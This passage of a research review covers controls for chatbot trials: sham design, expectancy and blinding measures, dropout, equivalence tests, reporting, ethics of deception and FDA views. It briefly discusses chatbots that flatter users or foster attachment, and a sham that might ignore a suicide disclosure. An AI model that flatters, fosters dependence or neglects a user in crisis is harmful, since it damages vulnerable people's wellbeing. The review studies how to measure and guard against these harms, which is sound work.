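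More sophisticated software does not necessarily solve the problem. Tierney and colleagues tested several adjustment methods on datasets simulated from their texts, where they had a reliable estimate of the true effect. Two methods based on language models did worse than simpler ones based on word counts. The models' summaries of the texts apparently included humility, the feature under test. For a minority of texts, this made it hard to find a comparable text with the opposite level of humility.

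*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) instead uses the internal state of the model that generated the texts. Tierney and colleagues object to an earlier version of this method because it depends on an untestable assumption about that state. Statistical adjustment may still be the only option for old conversation logs, but in a new experiment researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by controlling the text beforehand.

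### Do both groups expect the same benefit?

Two chatbots can match in length, accuracy and time but still lead people to expect different amounts of improvement. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot and colleagues, 2013) argues that giving the control group its own activity is better than having no contact with it, but does not by itself rule out a placebo effect. Researchers can credit the treatment with a better result only if both groups expected the same improvement. For example, people may expect a fast action game, but not a slow puzzle game, to sharpen their attention.

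In many trials, researchers have not checked whether the conditions differed only as intended. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of 19 studies with healthy older adults, found that only four had measured expectations. Ten had no active control, and nine of those reported a positive result.

Boot and colleagues recommend measuring expectations or using designs that control for them. Questionnaires usually cover both credibility, which is how sensible the treatment seems, and expectancy, which is how much the person thinks they will improve. The two can differ. For example, most people believed the sham for opioid addiction was a real treatment but did not expect it to change their drug use. The questions should also be about the outcome being tested, because someone may expect a chatbot to be entertaining without expecting it to reduce loneliness.

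If participants know that some of them are using a sham, researchers can also ask which version people think they have. A blinding index is the proportion of people in a group who guess correctly minus the proportion who guess wrongly. Suppose 100 people use the real chatbot, and 60 guess that it is real, 20 guess that it is a sham and 20 are unsure. Their index is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If 100 other people use the sham, and 50 guess that it is real, 30 guess that it is a sham and 20 are unsure, their index is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20.

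An index of zero in each group would mean that correct and wrong guesses balanced out, but the groups can be equally hopeful without indices of zero. If both groups had held the same beliefs about which chatbot they had, their indices would have been equal in size with opposite signs, such as 0.40 and −0.40. In the example, users of the real chatbot were somewhat more likely than the control group to believe they had it, so hope could explain part of any advantage.

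### When to ask

Participants' guesses about which chatbot they had are hard to interpret late in a study because people use their own improvement as a clue. Suppose 70% of people improve with the real chatbot and 50% with the sham. In both groups, 80% of people who improve guess that they had the real chatbot, as do 40% of the others. By the end, 68% of the real group and 60% of the sham group will guess "real", even if nobody noticed anything suspicious about the sham. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the sham was unconvincing, when the difference arose because the treatment worked.

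Asking before assignment avoids this problem but cannot show how people react to their chatbot. Asking after a short first conversation is a good compromise, because people have formed an impression but have had little time to improve. Researchers can ask again at the end to see whether hope faded faster in one group, as long as they do not use the later answers to measure initial hope.

Asking questions before the treatment can also bias the results. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between asking before the treatment, which can change how people respond to it, and asking afterwards, when the treatment may already have influenced their answers. Some studies cited in the paper found that the influence of earlier questions can last for weeks. For example, asking whether a chatbot will relieve loneliness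 might make people look for signs of relief. Researchers could ask a random half of each group before the treatment and check whether its effect differs between those people and the rest.

If expectations differ, adjusting for them afterwards has the same weakness as adjusting for use. People who expect little from a warm chatbot may be more pessimistic in general than people who expect little from a neutral one. Researchers can instead revise the sham before the main trial, or vary what participants are told about the chatbot independently of which chatbot they use, as in a balanced placebo design. They also have to decide whether hope is part of the effect they want to measure. If warmth helps partly by making people hopeful, equalising hope would remove some of that effect.

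### Running a trial without knowing who has what

Software can assign participants, send reminders and collect questionnaires, so a chatbot trial, unlike a psychotherapy trial, can run without any staff knowing who has which version. The Woebot trial with generative AI was double-blind, as was a 348-participant trial of two games for ADHD in the review by Bos and colleagues.

Staff can still learn by accident which version a participant used. Anyone who reads a transcript may recognise the warm version, so people who answer participants' questions should not have access to conversations. Data analysts can work with groups labelled A and B until they have settled the main analysis. Version names should not reveal what each version is for. Abukar and colleagues called their three assistants Titan, Europa and Neptune, and revealed the personalities only at the end.

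Blinding participants is harder. Students on the same course might compare chatbots, and people who use several versions in turn will notice the differences. Randomly assigning whole classes would reduce contact between students using different versions, but it usually requires many more participants.

### When people stop chatting or leave

Uneven dropout can bias even a well-matched comparison, so researchers should distinguish people who stop using the chatbot from people who leave the study. Someone who stops using it after two days can still complete the final questionnaire, and including their answers in the analysis preserves the random assignment.

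Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a warm chatbot and 100 to a neutral one, but only 90 people in the warm group and 70 in the neutral group answer at the end. Of those who answer, 54 in the warm group (60%) and 35 in the neutral group (50%) feel less lonely, so the warm chatbot seems to have an advantage of 10 percentage points. But if none of the people missing from the warm group and all of those missing from the neutral group felt less lonely, the true figures would be 54% and 65%. If the reverse were true, they would be 64% and 35%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from an 11-point disadvantage to a 29-point advantage for the warm chatbot, before considering chance.

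These extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on the missing people. Equal dropout rates would not remove the uncertainty, because a warm chatbot might drive away private people while a neutral one drove away lonely people.

Conditions can also stop being comparable when researchers measure an outcome only among people who respond. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from people with non-Latino white names and 64.8% from people with Latino names. The original study also compared how friendly the replies were. That comparison is biased, because officials who would answer emails from only one of these groups appear in only one side of the comparison. A company would make the same mistake if it compared satisfaction only among people who returned to each chatbot for a second conversation.

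### Claims of no difference

Researchers often treat two versions as equal after finding no significant difference in length, accuracy or expectancy. These checks need the equivalence test described earlier for shams, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the chosen margin.

Suppose researchers want to show that a warm chatbot's accuracy is within 2 percentage points of a neutral one's, and both are right about 85% of the time. If each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the confidence interval would extend about 2.6 points either side of the observed difference, so the test would fail even if the scores were identical. Each version would need to answer about 5,500 questions for an 80% chance of passing, or fewer if both answered the same questions. Software can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers have little excuse for a weak check of accuracy.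 Checking that people's expectations match with similar precision costs much more.

Yazan and colleagues found no significant effect of warmth on participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. But their figures imply a 90% interval in which the warm chatbot could have cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half or raised them by about a fifth. The experiment therefore cannot show that warmth leaves accuracy unchanged, even apart from the problems with its adjustments.

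### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know exactly what each group received.

| Details to publish | What they let readers check |
|---|---|
| Model version and dates of use | Whether the model or the facts it discussed changed during the trial |
| Full prompts for all conditions | What "warm" and "neutral" meant |
| Randomness settings, tools and message limits | Whether both versions had the same abilities |
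| Transcripts | Length, accuracy, agreement and features nobody planned to measure |
| Expectations, use and dropout in each group | Whether hope and attention matched |
| Starting and final scores in each group | Whether the treatment group improved or the control group got worse |

The dates matter because the correct answer to a question can change. In one question, Yazan and colleagues asked which country had the largest forested area per person. The correct answer was Suriname when they ran the experiment, but later became Guyana. Anyone who repeated the study with the same questions and a newer source would mark the original correct answer as wrong.

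The control group needs as full a description as the treatment group. "A neutral prompt" could mean no instructions about style, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues, or an instruction to avoid all emotion. Scores are often reported incompletely too. Bos and colleagues found 43 sham-controlled trials with results, and 11 of them reported how the treatment compared with the sham but not how much the sham group changed.

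Transcripts are the most useful record, because other researchers can use them to measure features that the original team overlooked. They are also the hardest to share, since the details of a conversation may identify a participant even after researchers remove names. If publishing the transcripts would be unsafe, researchers can share them with approved colleagues, or publish the measurements with the chatbots' replies to invented messages.

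## When is it acceptable to give participants a sham or a false description?

Informed consent means that people agree to take part in a study knowing what may happen to them. A sham works best on people who do not know they have it, so fully informing participants makes the sham less convincing.

### Compromises between honesty and concealment

Researchers usually compromise by telling all participants that they will be randomly assigned to one of two programs, that one program lacks a component that may help, and that they will learn which one they used when the study ends. The researchers withhold only the assignment and say nothing false. Participants may expect less benefit than customers of a finished product would, but their initial expectations should be the same in both study groups.

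Researchers can give fewer people the sham by assigning two people to the real chatbot for each one assigned to the sham. If a trial with equal groups needs 200 people, a two-to-one trial needs 225 for the same precision. The number using the sham falls from 100 to 75, but the number using an unproven chatbot rises from 100 to 150.

Gallegos and colleagues concealed more, telling users of their sham app for opioid addiction only that they were evaluating an app with information about substance use. This was true, but it left out that the team had designed the app to have no therapeutic value. The omission was fairly safe because everyone was taking medication for their addiction and had been in stable outpatient treatment for at least four weeks. It would have been harder to defend if people had joined the study instead of seeking treatment.

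False descriptions, such as telling people that a chatbot is manipulative when it isn't, go further than leaving information out. Researchers can ask participants to consent to being misled within limits, which is known as authorised deception. They tell participants beforehand that some of what they hear about the system may be untrue and that the researchers will correct it afterwards. Researchers should not mislead participants about anything that might change their decision to take part, such as the risks, the emergency arrangements and who will read their messages. The warning may make people doubt every description, which weakens the effect under study.

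Sometimes researchers can avoid lying by giving each group a different true description. They could tell one group that the developers trained the chatbot to respond supportively, and another that it produces text by predicting likely words. These descriptions differ less than "caring" and "manipulative" do, so a study would probably need more participants to detect their effect.

Researchers who conceal or misstate something owe participants a debriefing that explains what was hidden and why. Gallegos and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the app before revealing that it was a sham, so that the revelation wouldn't influence their answers. They then asked whether participants had suspected anything. One participant was glad to hear that there was more to the app.

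Debriefing matters more when a chatbot has judged something participants did in their own lives. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, instructions determined whether the model approved or condemned what participants had done in a real conflict. People in such a study need to be told afterwards that the verdict was set before they typed anything. Even then, some may keep the impression it gave them.

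Researchers can also offer the sham group the active version after the last follow-up. This is fairer to people who gave their time, but offering it earlier would end the comparison. The offer has little value if the trial finds that the active version is ineffective.

### When is it defensible to withhold a treatment?

The usual ethical standard is equipoise, which is uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better. Whether it exists depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Some chatbots have clearly beaten waiting lists, but they are much less certain to beat a well-built sham. A sham can therefore be easier to justify than a waiting list, even though it involves more concealment.

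Equipoise also changes as evidence accumulates. In an early trial of a new technique, the control group goes without something that may be useless. Once good trials have shown that one chatbot works, the developers of a second would have to explain why their control group should get a sham rather than the first chatbot.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, generally requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. It allows a placebo if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons to use one and going without the proven treatment does not expose people to additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Depression has proven treatments, so a sham trial with depressed people has to meet the second condition or let everyone keep their usual care, so that the sham group misses only the unproven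 treatment.

People who have no other care are a harder case. For its November 2025 advisory meeting on generative AI and mental health, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a hypothetical patient with major depression who had consistently refused therapy but was willing to try software. A sham would not deprive this patient of therapy they would otherwise accept. But they might not look for help if they got worse, because they would believe they were already in treatment, whereas people on a waiting list know that they are untreated.

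Researchers can limit this danger by measuring symptoms every week and deciding in advance when a clinician will step in. For example, they might call anyone whose depression score rises by five points and move them to an established treatment if necessary. They can also exclude people at high risk, but then they learn less about the patients who may need the chatbot most. The FDA's advisers wanted few exclusions, according to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

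### Suicidal thoughts in a conversation with a sham

Unlike a sugar pill, a sham chatbot has to respond to users, and a user may tell it about suicidal thoughts before telling anyone else. If the sham responded by asking for neutral details or changing the subject, it could do serious harm. The risk is greater if the researchers built the sham by instructing a model to avoid emotion, because the model might follow that instruction in an emergency.

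A sham needs the same safeguards as the real chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that software in the Therabot trial looked for signs of a crisis and offered ways to get help. Staff also read all messages in near real time, assessed risk and intervened clinically when needed. The safest arrangement is a separate program that checks messages in both groups and, when it detects danger, replaces the chatbot's answer with a prepared response that is the same for both. The sham app for opioid addiction also kept the real app's emergency contacts, although its designers said they did this to make the two versions look alike.

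These safeguards make the sham less inert. A call from a clinician is real help, and some people may feel better just from knowing that someone is reading. If both groups benefit equally, the comparison is still fair. But suppose a call reduces distress by 10 points, and staff call 10% of the treatment group and 15% of the sham group. The calls then lower average distress by 1 point in the treatment group and 1.5 in the sham group, so the chatbot's advantage looks half a point smaller than it is. Researchers should therefore report the number of interventions in each group. The result also applies only to a chatbot monitored by staff, and few commercial products have such monitoring.

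Trials are too small to show that a safeguard is reliable. A safeguard that caught all 20 disclosures in a trial could still miss up to about 14% of disclosures in the long run (the upper 95% limit). Researchers can test it beforehand on hundreds of invented messages, which they should run through both versions. At the FDA meeting, two speakers from MIT described a similar method that uses simulated people to test how chatbots handle crises without putting patients at risk.

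### Giving people a persona that may harm them

In trials of chatbots that flatter users or foster strong attachment, researchers suspect that the treatment itself is harmful. Participants can expect little benefit, so the trial is justified only if the knowledge will protect others and the additional risk is small.

Both arguments applied to the British steering trials. A third of participants in the month-long trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* estimates that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial chatbot at a steering strength of 0.28. The two warm versions, at 0.5 and 1, were more relationship-seeking than that, but not to an unfamiliar degree.

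The researchers obtained approval from two review bodies and limited the daily conversations to five to ten minutes. They also capped the steering strength at 1, mainly because stronger steering damaged the chatbot's other abilities. Participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end a session and alert the team. They received educational material every week, and at the end they were given an explanation of the study's aims and advice on relationships with AI.

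Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Neither fact is strong evidence of safety, because attachment grows slowly and can feel pleasant, so people may not recognise it as harm. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. About 800 people used the warm versions, which implies about 35 additional cases. Far fewer people may have been seriously harmed, because the classification was loose.

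Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. The trial took its last measurements at the final session, so it did not record how quickly the sadness faded. A short survey a month later would have helped.

Users can hardly change a steered chatbot's manner by asking. This keeps the dose constant, which is a scientific strength, but it is also an ethical weakness because a participant who found the chatbot too intimate could not get it to act more distant. Such trials therefore especially need an easy way for participants to leave without losing pay.

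Researchers can often learn about a chatbot's harmful trait by reducing it. If ordinary chatbots flatter people, a trial can compare an ordinary one with a less flattering version, so that nobody gets more flattery than they would outside the trial. This design doesn't show the effects of greater flattery, and it provides little evidence about people in crisis, who may be the most easily harmed and whom researchers have most reason to exclude.

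### What regulators expect

In 2023, Bos and colleagues found no specific guidance on digital shams from the FDA or European regulators. Some products had nevertheless used them on the way to the American market, while others had not:

| Product | Condition | Control | Result and main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EndeavorRx, a video game | ADHD | A different video game | Only the treatment group improved on the main outcome, but the groups' engagement was not compared |
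| EaseVRx, a virtual reality program | Pain | The same headset without the active program | Both groups improved, the treatment group more |
| reSET-O, an app | Opioid addiction | Usual treatment | People stayed in treatment longer, but having any app might have helped |

The FDA has since become more explicit. It asked for the sham version of the opioid app KIOS and reviewed the design before the developers built it. Its clearest general description of sham controls is in the *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Because placebo responses are high in behavioural health, trials typically use a sham or active control that matches the device "in all aspects, except for the specific therapeutic element". The agency lists content, usability, time on task and frequency of use among the features to keep similar, and recommends an independent check of the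 blinding before the main trial. But the document carries a disclaimer that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

That description comes from experience with products that do not use AI, and the FDA did not claim to know how to apply it to a chatbot. According to Law360, Pamela Scott, an assistant director at the agency, asked the committee for advice on blinding and on "what reasonable control arms would be".

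FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) covers only part of this question. It reports that committee members felt waiting lists "may not be ideal" and records support for stronger comparisons. A sham, usual care or an established therapy could each be one. The committee also wanted products to state clearly that the AI is not a human therapist. An experiment that presents a chatbot as human can test a theory about empathy, but it doesn't show how patients would respond to a product that followed this advice.

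In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to evaluate them before sale (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that treats depression without a clinician would probably rank high on both. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the framework to inform how much evidence companies must provide. The FDA received hundreds of other comments, Reuter reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

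Moen (2026) reports in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page published by an app company, that none of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in late September 2026 was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Developers of therapy chatbots therefore have no authorised example to copy.

### Does a practical question need a sham?

Patients, doctors and insurers never have to choose between a chatbot and a sham. If a chatbot helps people more than what they use now, the benefit is worth having even if it comes from hope or a daily routine. A sham-controlled trial subtracts those benefits from the measured effect, and some of its participants spend weeks using a program designed not to help. Comparing the chatbot with usual care avoids both problems. Bradley Karlin, of the US health research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA's advisers that insurers now expect evidence from ordinary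 use as well as from randomised trials.

Bos and colleagues reply that outperforming no treatment or a waiting list cannot show that the active ingredient caused the benefit. Knowing the cause also matters in practice. If any engaging app would have helped as much as reSET-O, clinics could offer a cheaper one. If a chatbot's warmth increases users' attachment but doesn't improve their health, developers could leave it out. And a company that replaces the underlying model every few months needs to know which features to preserve.

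"What people use now" also varies. Caroline Pearson, of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told the committee that digital tools show the greatest benefit for people who receive no other care. Many of those people can already use a general chatbot, so a practical trial may need to compare a therapy chatbot with a general one rather than with nothing.

A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot doesn't need a sham if it compares the chatbot with what its patients would otherwise use. A developer who claims that a particular therapeutic technique makes the chatbot work needs a control without that technique, and has to accept concealing some information from participants.
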